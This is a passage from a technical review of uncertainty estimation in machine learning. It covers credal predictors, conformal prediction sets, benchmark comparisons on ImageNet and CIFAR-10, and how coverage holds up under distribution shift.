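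The conformalized predictor can reach any chosen coverage rate on such data, but its sets will be large if the underlying model is poor. On MiceBone, a 90% guarantee would require a radius well above 0.22. The predictor also needs label distributions for calibration, and Hofman and colleagues reserve a fifth of the annotated data for this.

### A 90% rate that most inputs do not share equally

Label distributions can also be used to test the conditional coverage of ordinary conformal prediction. Hofman and colleagues calibrated four standard scores at a 90% target, using the average of an ensemble as the classifier. They drew one label at random from each image's recorded distribution, calibrated on half of the test images and evaluated on the other half. For each evaluation image, they added up the recorded shares of the classes in the prediction set and checked whether the total reached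 90%.

On MiceBone, all four scores had a marginal coverage of 90%, but their sets covered at least 90% of the annotators' votes on only 74% to 79% of the images. APS reached this target on the most images, with sets averaging 1.82 classes. One minus the predicted probability reached it on the fewest and gave the smallest sets, averaging 1.46 classes. On the Synthetic data, marginal coverage was also about 90%, but only 61% to 64% of the images reached the target. Images on which the annotators agree raise the average, because a set that contains their common answer covers 100% of the votes.

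These shares are uncertain because a few votes can decide whether a set reaches 90% coverage. With 15 votes, a set passes if at most one annotator chose a class outside it. A set with a true conditional coverage of 95% fails this test 17% of the time, and one with a true conditional coverage of 85% passes it 32% of the time. The true share on MiceBone could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

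## Benchmarks: whether credal uncertainty picks out errors and unfamiliar inputs

Few data sets have 15 labels per image, let alone 100. Most credal predictors in use learn from one label per example, so their developers cannot check whether the predicted sets contain the true label distribution. Instead, they check whether uncertainty scores are high for the classifier's errors (selective prediction) and for inputs from an unfamiliar source (out-of-distribution detection).

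### From three networks to one score

The usual starting point is a *deep ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Suppose three such networks classify the blurred photograph as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Range | 0.4–0.6 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.1–0.3 |

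The credal wrapper keeps every distribution that fits the three ranges. This set is 1.5 times as large as the set of all mixtures of the three predictions, which credal ensembling uses. For example, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) fits the ranges, but no mixture produces it. To get a single prediction, the wrapper starts from the lower bounds and adds the same fraction of each class's range, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The lower bounds add up to 0.8, which is 0.2 short of 1, and the widths of the ranges add up to 0.5. The fraction is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the prediction is (0.48, 0.34, 0.18).

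The usual credal score for epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Here the highest is 1.571 bits, for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the lowest is 1.295 bits, for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the score is about 0.28 bits. A standard deep ensemble uses *mutual information*, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Here that is 1.459 − 1.409 = 0.05 bits.

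Both scores are zero if the networks agree exactly, but they can rank inputs differently because a single outlying network can set one end of the range behind the credal score, while mutual information averages over all the networks. Suppose there are ten networks and two classes. If nine networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.5, the credal score is 0.92 bits and the mutual information is 0.15. If five networks give 0.92 and five give 0.5, the credal score falls to 0.60 while the mutual information rises to 0.17.

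The credal score also depends on where the ranges lie. A range from 0.8 to 1 gives a score of 0.72 bits, and an equally wide range from 0.4 to 0.6 gives only 0.03, because entropy is nearly flat around an even split.

### Other ways to obtain the set

In *credal deep ensembles*, each network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. The ordinary loss trains the upper bounds, and a loss that concentrates on the hardest training examples trains the lower bounds, a split similar to the two heads of POCC. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that all the networks use the same setting for which examples count as hardest, so they still differ mainly because of their random starting weights. They argue that such differences reflect chance in training more than any real gap in knowledge.

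Their own method, CreDRO, trains each network on only the fraction δ of each batch with the highest losses, and δ rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 1 across the ensemble. With five networks and batches of 128, the networks learn from 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples per batch. Each value of δ represents an assumption about how far future data may differ from the training data, since high-loss examples may belong to groups that are rare in training but common in use. These examples may also be mislabelled, in which case the networks with a low δ would concentrate on the errors.

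*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) builds the credal set from the predictions of every plausible model. A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed labels, and its *relative likelihood* is this product divided by the highest one that any model achieves. A model is plausible if its relative likelihood is at least α. For example, if a coin lands heads six times in ten, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6, and at α = 0.9 the plausible values run from about 0.53 to 0.67. A fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so it is excluded at α = 0.9 but included at α = 0.8.

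Löhr and colleagues approximate the set of plausible neural networks, which can't be enumerated, by training an ensemble and stopping each member at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. They also start each member with a strong bias towards one class, so that the initial credal set fills the whole triangle and shrinks as the networks learn. By contrast, an ordinary ensemble starts with a small credal set, because its untrained members all predict something close to the uniform distribution and appear to agree before they have learned anything.

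Taken literally, the criterion becomes very strict on large data sets. With 50,000 training images, a network whose average loss is only 0.00002 above the best has a relative likelihood of 0.37.

All these methods require several networks, but *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses one. The method adds the same constant t to one class's raw score for all training images, and finds the lowest and highest t that keep the relative likelihood above α. Adding these two values to the class's score for a new image gives the probability range for that class. The method needs no retraining, so it works with large models such as CLIP, which links images and text.

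Adding t to a class's raw score multiplies the odds of that class by eᵗ. If t can range from −0.5 to 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.50 becomes the range 0.38 to 0.62, and 0.99 becomes 0.984 to 0.994. Decalibration uses the same limits on t for every image, so it gives two images with the same predicted distribution the same credal set, even if one prediction is well supported and the other is for an unfamiliar photograph.

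### A common benchmark

Each method's developers report good results for it. Wang and colleagues found that CreDRO beat both the standard deep ensemble and earlier credal methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at selective prediction on medical data. They also report that the credal wrapper estimates epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the ensemble whose predictions it uses. Löhr and colleagues report strong detection of unfamiliar inputs with relative likelihood. Decalibration's developers claim only competitive detection, but with orders of magnitude less computation.

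Such comparisons differ in their networks, data and tuning. The *probly* benchmark tests 23 methods under one protocol, with three runs each. Its authors include the developers of relative likelihood and decalibration, so some caution is warranted, although decalibration ranked near the bottom.

For ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, Hofman and colleagues used a standard network, ResNet-50. They scored selective prediction by average accuracy over all rates of declining, as in the POCC experiments. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would score 0.80 if it declined images at random and 0.98 if it declined all its errors first. They scored detection of unfamiliar images by the *AUROC*, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. "Near" images come from classes similar to ImageNet's, and "far"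 images are textures and wildlife photographs. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes.

| Method | ImageNet: selective | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: selective | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
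| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Decalibration | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.600 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

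The deep ensemble does best at selective prediction on ImageNet, but it scores only 0.008 higher than a single network, and most of the other methods score lower than the single network. An ensemble of ten also takes about 25 hours to train, compared with three for one network. Part of the ensemble's gain probably comes from better predictions rather than better ranking, because averaging usually raises accuracy. The relative likelihood method, which ranks images using its whole ensemble but takes its predictions from one network, scored exactly the same as the single network.

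The methods differ more in detection. The credal methods built on ensembles lead in all four columns, ahead of the standard ensemble. Credal Bayesian networks, which combine several Bayesian networks with different priors, match them on ImageNet but do no better than the single network on CIFAR-10.

The last two rows are *evidential* models, which train one network to output a Dirichlet distribution over label distributions. They score below the single network in every column. This is consistent with what Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue, that a network cannot learn how widely to spread such a distribution from data with one label per item. A third evidential model, the natural posterior network, scored 0.256 and 0.220 at detection on CIFAR-10, so it usually gave the familiar image higher uncertainty than the unfamiliar one.

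Decalibration does even worse than the single network whose predictions it starts from. This may be because of how its uncertainty score behaves, if that score is the entropy difference used for the other credal methods. With two classes, if the odds can change by up to a factor of two in either direction, a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.39 bits and an even split only 0.08. An unfamiliar image for which the network gives two classes nearly equal probability would therefore get a lower uncertainty score than a familiar image it classifies fairly confidently.

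### Ensembling or credal sets

The credal wrapper in this benchmark uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so any difference between the two must come from how they turn the networks' predictions into a score. The table splits the wrapper's total gain in AUROC into two steps.

| Detection task | Single network | Gain from the ensemble | Further gain from the credal score |
|---|---|---|---|
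| ImageNet, near | 0.777 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet, far | 0.779 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.872 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.912 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The ensemble accounts for most of the gain in two tasks, and the credal score accounts for most of it in the other two. In selective prediction on ImageNet, the credal step lowered the result from 0.935 to 0.930. The ImageNet rows may understate what ensembling can do, because all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks started from scratch.

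It is less clear whether the credal set itself causes the further gain, because the wrapper also changes the formula for the score. Hofman and colleagues tested the effect of the formula by scoring the same ensembles in three ways, without any credal set. One variant measures uncertainty by the expected rate of wrong answers. Its epistemic part is zero whenever all networks name the same top class, as in the example where all three networks favour cat. Switching from mutual information to this variant lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC for near images from 0.901 to 0.799 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.783 to 0.722 on ImageNet. These changes are several times as large as the gains from the credal score. In selective prediction, however, the choice of formula made little difference for most methods.

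Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. From the same predictions, they built a uniform distribution over the individual predictions and a credal set of class ranges, and scored each with three measures. The credal measures were the entropy difference, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes, and a measure of how many classes the set leaves open. They used six underlying models and 14 benchmarks, with ten runs of each configuration. Neither representation was better under every measure, and the two differed more in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in selective prediction.

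The results for relative likelihood raise a similar doubt about what makes a method work. Hofman and colleagues set α to 1 in the benchmark, so every member had to fit the data about as well as the best model. That removes the planned variation in likelihood and leaves mainly an ensemble whose members start with different biases. Its good detection scores are therefore evidence for diverse starting points, but they provide little evidence about the definition of plausibility.

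Some evidence suggests that the size of a credal set provides information that the model's confidence does not. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) compared six kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and found that entropy closely followed confidence, while a measure of credal set size had almost no correlation with it. A score that merely repeated the confidence could not improve on a single network's ranking. However, a low correlation with confidence doesn't show that a score is useful, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with confidence.

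### Choosing which examples to label

*Active learning* tests epistemic uncertainty more directly. The learner starts with a few labelled examples and, in each round, receives labels for the unlabelled examples it is most uncertain about. Epistemic uncertainty should be the best guide to which examples to label, because it is the kind that more data can reduce. Hofman and colleagues compared it with random selection and with *margin sampling*, which picks the examples where a single network's two highest class probabilities are closest. The table gives the average accuracy over all rounds.

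| Method | Letters | Synthetic table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Credal wrapper, epistemic | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Credal wrapper, total | 0.960 | 0.858 | 0.835 |

With a single network on the synthetic data, choosing examples to label by epistemic uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random, and adding aleatoric uncertainty helped. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are informative. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did best, but mostly because they are stronger classifiers. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched a single network that used margin sampling.

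These results give no reason to prefer a credal score for this purpose. On the synthetic data, the relative likelihood method, which did well at detection, reached only 0.480 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.510 with total uncertainty. The theory could still be correct, since a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty would also fail.

### Scoring inputs by their conformal p-values

Conformal prediction can also rank inputs, and it needs only one network. The obvious score is the number of classes in the prediction set, but it is coarse. Suppose that, with 99 calibration examples, two inputs have the possibility degrees (1, 0.90, 0.02) and (1, 0.06, 0.02). At an error rate of 0.05, both get a set of two classes, although the second input's second class, at 0.06, is barely above the threshold.

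Chau and colleagues instead compute scores from the credal set that the p-values define, after raising the largest p-value to 1. One score is the second-largest degree, which is 0.90 for the first input and 0.06 for the second. Another is the *generalized Hartley measure*, which for these credal sets equals log₂ of the number of classes in the prediction set, averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. For the first input, the prediction set has three classes for error rates below 0.02, two for rates from 0.02 to 0.90, and one above that, so the score is 0.02 × 1.585 + 0.88 × 1 = 0.91 bits. For the second input, it is 0.07 bits.

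For a general credal set, this measure requires a sum over all groups of classes, and 20 classes form about a million groups. Conformal sets are simpler because their prediction sets are nested. As the error rate falls, classes enter one at a time in the order of their p-values, so only one group of each size matters, and the computation takes a single pass through the classes once the p-values are sorted.

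Chau and colleagues show that both scores belong to a family of weighted sums of the degrees of all classes except the top one. At one end, all these classes have equal weight, at the other only the second-ranked class counts, and the Hartley measure lies in between.

In their experiments on selective prediction and on detecting shifted data, these scores often recovered ranking information that the size of the prediction set loses. They beat scores computed directly from the network's probabilities only for some combinations of task and nonconformity score. This weakens the case for using them, because the network's probabilities are available without calibration data.

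Raising the largest p-value to 1 can hide unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the score is one minus the predicted probability, and the network is so accurate that 98 of the 99 calibration examples score below 0.40 and the other scores 0.65. A prediction of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) then has p-values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which become (1, 0.01, 0.01). A prediction of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) leads to the same three degrees. Every uncertainty score in the family is therefore the same for both inputs, although the first prediction is close to uniform. Only the first input's largest raw p-value, 0.02, still indicates that the input may be unfamiliar. The p-values lose their guarantee on unfamiliar inputs, but they can still be useful for ranking.

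Chau and colleagues prove that in the common forms of split conformal regression, the credal set that describes how outcomes rank against the calibration data is the same for every input, so no fixed uncertainty score computed from it can tell two inputs apart. If the nonconformity score is the distance between the outcome and the prediction, for example, then at every input some outcome matches the prediction exactly and others lie at every possible distance from it, so the full range of p-values always occurs. In classification, by contrast, there are only a few classes, and their p-values differ from input to input. The theorem holds even for scores that make some prediction intervals wider than others, so the width of the interval can still be informative where the credal set of ranks is not.

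### Is an unfamiliar input the right test?

Much of the evidence for credal predictors comes from out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty about which class an input belongs to differs from uncertainty about whether it comes from the training distribution. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

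A network can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network has good reason to be unsure of the label even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared these with unfamiliar photographs, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores did no better than chance at identifying images of striped textures as unfamiliar. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

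Li and colleagues object in particular to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, the learner becomes certain of its parameters and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian output layer that separated aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features from another network. As they added training examples, detection got worse and approached that of a network with no epistemic uncertainty. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could therefore fail to detect unfamiliar inputs.

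The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A linear layer has few parameters, so enough data will determine them and thereby fix the predictions for every input, including inputs unlike any in the data. A more flexible learner could remain uncertain in regions without training data, and its members' predictions could continue to differ there. When uncertainty about a simple model's parameters vanishes, it may only mean that the model is too inflexible to represent uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

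The point about aeroplanes is harder to answer. No distribution over "cat" and "dog" is right for an aeroplane, so no credal set is more correct than another. A blurred cat or a drawing of a cat does have a right answer, and a wide credal set would express ignorance about it.

The *probly* results give the objection some further support. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores of a single network by one constant, so it adds no information about what the network has seen. Yet it raised the AUROC for far images on ImageNet from 0.779 to 0.803, more than half the gain from a deep ensemble, and for near images it did slightly better than the ensemble. Good detection also does not imply valid credal sets. Credal ensembling and the credal wrapper are among the best detectors, but on MiceBone their sets did not contain the annotators' distribution for more than 95% of the images.

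The case for keeping the test is partly practical, since a warning about unfamiliar inputs is useful whatever one calls the quantity behind it. Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty, so Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of representations, judge scores by how well they work in tasks where they should help. They also argue that a good epistemic score should not be high for a familiar image just because the image is ambiguous, since ambiguity is aleatoric. This suggests a sharper test, in which unfamiliar images are compared only with familiar ones that many annotators found ambiguous. A score that merely measures doubt about the label would fail this test. Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on ordinary uncertainty scores, and it would be worth repeating with credal ones.

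### From scores to decisions

A decision can use the whole credal set, rather than only the single number used for ranking. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, consider users who care most about the worst outcomes, as in medicine. Their criterion is the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over the worst share τ of cases, such as the worst 5%.

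This criterion changes the best prediction even when the true probabilities are known. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is cross-entropy, and only losses above 0.5 count. Predicting (0.8, 0.2) gives a loss of 0.22 if class 1 occurs and 1.61 if class 2 does. Lowering the first probability to 0.61 raises the first loss to 0.5, which still doesn't count, and cuts the second to 0.93. The best prediction is therefore (0.61, 0.39).

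In practice the true probabilities are unknown, and errors in the small ones matter most here. Löhr and colleagues therefore protect against the least favourable distribution in a credal set. Their method for building the set, CreWare, uses the training examples close to the new input in the network's internal representation, with more weight on closer ones. The class shares among these neighbours provide an estimate, and the set contains every distribution whose relative likelihood on the neighbours is at least α. Suppose the estimate is (0.8, 0.2) and α is 0.5. The probability of class 1 then ranges from 0.63 to 0.92 if the weights add up to 10, but only from 0.785 to 0.815 if they add up to 1,000. Unlike the sets from decalibration, these sets widen where training examples are sparse, even if the estimate stays the same.

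When all cases count equally (τ = 1), the rule selects the most even distribution in the set, which is (0.63, 0.37) when there is little evidence nearby and (0.785, 0.215) when there is plenty. With a smaller τ, it also guards against rare outcomes. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to the ordinary risk-averse prediction. Löhr and colleagues tested the method on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They found that it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

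This is a better argument for credal sets than most of the detection results, because it tests them on a task where a set is more useful than a score. But the protection covers only distributions inside the set, and whether the set contains the true one depends on which inputs the network represents as similar. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on distance in the network's representation separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network placed many of the dogs among the cats. CreWare would find plenty of neighbours for such a dog, most of them cats, and would return a narrow credal set.

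## Distribution shift: whether the promised coverage is delivered

A classifier can give an unfamiliar input a high uncertainty score and still classify it wrongly, so detecting a distribution shift does not ensure reliable predictions under it. Conformal prediction can also become unreliable under shift, because its coverage guarantee requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

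### A change in the mix of inputs

Suppose that nine in ten calibration photographs are sharp and one in ten is blurred. At a 90% target, the conformal sets contain the true class for 95% of the sharp photographs and 45% of the blurred ones, so coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. At a new site where half of the photographs are blurred, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70, although coverage for each kind of photograph is unchanged.

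The loss of 0.20 is the change in the share of blurred photographs, 0.4, times the gap in coverage between the two kinds, 0.5. If the sets covered both kinds equally often, no change in the mix could lower coverage. Methods that even out coverage between groups therefore protect against this type of shift. One example is the Bernoulli prediction sets of Javanmardi and colleagues, which raised coverage in the worst group in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments. If the groups change only in size, the lowest possible overall coverage is that of the worst group.

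The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each kind of photograph, since sets that cover 90% of each kind cover 90% of any mixture. But the user has to recognize which kind a new photograph is, and coverage can still fall below 90% if the blurred photographs at the new site are blurrier than the old ones.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses mixtures of subpopulations whose proportions are unknown in advance. Its ImageNet experiments use pretrained image networks with a modified last layer to estimate which subpopulation an image comes from. The experiments simulate a shift by arranging the 1,000 classes in a tree of broader categories and drawing the subpopulation proportions at random for each test environment.

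### Weighting the calibration examples

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee when the new mix is known. It weights each calibration example by how common its input is in the new data, divided by how common it is in the calibration data. In the example, a sharp photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a blurred one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The threshold is then set so that 90% of the total weight, rather than 90% of the examples, lies at or below it.

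With 900 sharp and 100 blurred calibration photographs, each kind has a total weight of 500. The old threshold admits only 70% of the weight, so it has to rise, perhaps until it admits 98% of the sharp photographs and 82% of the blurred ones. Coverage at the new site is then 90%, but the sets are larger for sharp photographs as well as blurred ones.

Weighting also reduces the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. It is only 360 for these 1,000 examples, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. Small calibration sets can produce uninformative prediction sets. The procedure adds the new input's weight to the total and treats its score as infinite, which replaces the "plus one" in the ordinary rule. With 36 sharp and 4 blurred calibration photographs, a new blurred photograph makes up 5/45, or 11%, of the total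 weight. That exceeds the allowed error rate of 10%, so its prediction set must contain every class.

The guarantee holds only under *covariate shift*, in which the frequencies of the inputs change but the class probabilities for a given input do not. If the same image is labeled "cat" at one site and "dog" at another, weighting the inputs cannot restore the guarantee. Weighting also cannot correct for kinds of input that never occur in the calibration data, because they would need an infinite weight.

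Users have to estimate the weights, for instance by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Suppose they estimate that 30% of the photographs at the new site are blurred, when the true share is 50%. The weights become 0.78 and 3, and the threshold might admit 97% of the sharp photographs and 74% of the blurred ones. Coverage would then be about 90% under the estimated mix but 85.5% under the true one.

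### How much coverage can a shift remove?

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss for any kind of shift. Imagine swapping the i-th calibration example with the new one, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole data set before and after the swap. Under exchangeability, every dᵢ is zero. If the user fixes weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 beforehand, coverage is at least

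1 − α − (Σ wᵢdᵢ)/(1 + Σ wᵢ).

In the photograph example, every dᵢ is 0.4, so equal weights guarantee about 50% coverage, whereas the actual coverage is 70%. The bound is lower because it must hold even if the sets miss every input that becomes more common.

The bound is more useful for choosing weights when data drift over time. Suppose 500 recent examples have a dᵢ of 0.02 and 500 older ones have 0.3. With equal weights, the shift could reduce coverage by up to 16 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the older examples to 0.1 lowers this to 4.5 points, and the effective sample size is still about 600. However, the distances are normally unknown, so the user can favour recent data without knowing what coverage this guarantees.

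### Guarding against a set of test distributions

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues take a more cautious approach in *Robust Validation* (2020). The user chooses a set of possible test distributions, and the procedure raises the threshold until coverage reaches the target under all of them. One way to define the set is to limit the *chi-square divergence* from the calibration distribution, which is the sum of (q − p)²/p over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's old probability and q its new one. If the threshold admits a share c of the calibration distribution, then for every test distribution with a divergence of at most ρ, coverage is at least

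c − √(ρc(1 − c)).

The shift in the photograph example has a divergence of 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 = 1.78. With this ρ and the usual c of 0.90, the worst-case coverage is 50%. To raise it to 90%, c has to be 0.995. The weighted threshold admitted only 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 96.4% of the calibration distribution. The new threshold has to admit 99.5% because we don't know which shift will occur. With 1,000 calibration examples, it depends on about the five largest scores.

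*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a set of distributions with two parameters, which allows every score to change by up to ε and a fraction ρ of them to change arbitrarily. To maintain coverage, it takes the quantile at 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α and adds ε. For α = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is the 95th percentile plus 0.02. This suits corruption that alters most images slightly and a few severely, but not the change of mix in the photograph example. Covering that shift without further knowledge would require ρ to be about 0.4, and the quantile level would then be 0.9 + 0.4, which exceeds 1.

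Both sets of test distributions are convex, so they are credal sets. Their members are joint distributions over inputs and labels, whereas the credal sets in earlier sections contain class distributions for a single input. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) build a theory of learning on sets of joint distributions and argue that a learner can infer these sets from several training sets, for example from different hospitals.

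A threshold that is high enough for each of a few known populations is also high enough for every mixture of them, as with the corners of a single input's credal set. In practice, it may therefore be enough to check only those populations. The drawback is that the most difficult population sets the threshold for all the others.

### Coverage on altered and long-tailed data

Labelled examples from the new site would solve the problem, but often only unlabelled ones are available. In *pseudo-calibration*, the classifier labels the new inputs itself. Its mistakes lower the threshold, as they do when calibrating on the most probable candidate of a partial label. Drawing the label at random from the predicted probabilities avoids this bias if the probabilities are right, which is doubtful after a shift.

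*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests such methods at a target of 80% on images with random changes in contrast, brightness and position, plus noise. The parameter σ sets the strength of all four. At σ = 2, the image can move by up to eight pixels, and the contrast factor ranges from −0.6 to 2.6, so some images turn into negatives. On handwritten digits at this strength, a tuned form of pseudo-calibration fell below the target coverage. Its coverage also changed by 7.7 percentage points when the experimenters repeated the comparison with separate sets of 2,500 images for each step, though sampling alone would typically change it by about one point. The coverage of the other methods changed by at most 0.9 points. Pseudo-calibration is therefore not a reliable substitute for labels when the shift is severe.

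Natural shifts can also be harmful, even when they are hard to see. Recht et al. (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, and classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested several conformal methods and families of networks on large image collections. Under distribution shift, performance deteriorated greatly and coverage fell below its guaranteed level. With long-tailed data, in which a few classes are common and many are rare, coverage was also below that level for many individual classes.

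Average coverage can hide such failures when many classes are rare. Suppose 300 of 1,000 classes are rare and together make up 3% of the calibration data. If the sets miss the true class for every example from these classes but contain it for 92.8% of the other examples, marginal coverage is still 90%. If all classes are equally common in use, coverage falls to 65%.

Models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so a change in the list of classes or their wording can change every predicted probability, even if the images stay the same. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) therefore audits conformal prediction for CLIP and two similar models under shifts in both images and vocabulary.

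Coverage can fall short even without a shift. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, point out that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% because the calibration set is small. A fair test of the shift's effect therefore compares coverage before and after the shift, using the same threshold, over many calibration sets.

### Recognizing noise without coping with it

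In their work on evidential classifiers, Caprio and colleagues tested credal predictors on deliberately damaged images. They trained them on clean handwritten digits from MNIST and compared three methods:

- A Bayesian baseline forms all mixtures of the predictions of three Bayesian networks.
- *Credal deep evidential classification* (CDEC) does the same with three evidential networks.
- *Interval deep evidential classification* (IDEC) uses only one of these evidential networks. It multiplies each predicted probability by any factor between 1 and 1 + d, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

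For IDEC with d = 1, a predicted probability of 0.50 becomes a range from 0.33 to 0.67. The test applied three kinds of damage to the same 2,000 images. The table gives accuracy, followed by the AUROC for using epistemic uncertainty to tell damaged images from their clean versions. The first row gives accuracy on all 10,000 clean test images.

| Images | Bayesian baseline | CDEC | IDEC |
|---|---|---|---|
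| Clean | 97.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Moved three pixels to the right | 59.7%, 0.875 | 61.7%, 0.925 | 53.2%, 0.880 |
| Random noise | 90.3%, 0.788 | 47.9%, 0.934 | 50.5%, 0.841 |
| Central square blanked out | 71.5%, 0.756 | 74.8%, 0.814 | 69.1%, 0.794 |

Under noise, CDEC was the best detector but the worst classifier, while the Bayesian baseline was the worst detector but the best classifier. These results may be connected, because noise that disrupts the networks' predictions could also make those predictions disagree. A high detection score can therefore mean that noise easily disrupts the predictions. CDEC might still be preferable if a person can review every flagged image, but a system that must classify images without human review would need the Bayesian baseline.

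The experiment also shows a conformal guarantee failing on noisy images. For each image, Caprio and colleagues measure the total variation distance from IDEC's credal set to the farthest member of CDEC's. They then use conformal risk control on 5,000 clean images to choose IDEC's width d so that this distance averages at most 0.02. On clean test images the average was 0.023, slightly over the limit, which is possible because the guarantee averages over calibration sets. On noisy images it was 0.347, about 17 times the limit.

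If losses lie between 0 and 1, IDEC can understate the worst expected loss of a decision that CDEC's set allows by at most this distance. Even a distance of zero would not make the predictions reliable, because CDEC itself was wrong on more than half of the noisy images. The experiment did not measure whether prediction sets contained the true class on damaged images, so it shows a loss of fidelity to another model, not a loss of label coverage.

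Caprio and colleagues note that the calibration images must undergo the same random damage as the future ones. Training on damaged images alone would therefore not restore the guarantee. For several kinds of damage, they prove that the user can calibrate a width for each kind and use the largest. This is also a worst-case approach, but it covers a short list of populations instead of all those within a divergence limit.

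### A stream of loan applications

When data arrive one at a time and the true label follows each prediction, the model can keep learning. Hofman and colleagues demonstrate this with the *probly* package on synthetic loan applications, running each of four scenarios ten times. The classifier is an adaptive random forest of ten decision trees that updates after every example.

| What changes | When | What happened |
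|---|---|---|
| Applicants, from older and well paid to younger and less well paid | Suddenly, after 2,000 examples | Epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high |
| The same change of applicants | Gradually, between 1,000 and 2,000 examples | Epistemic uncertainty hardly changed |
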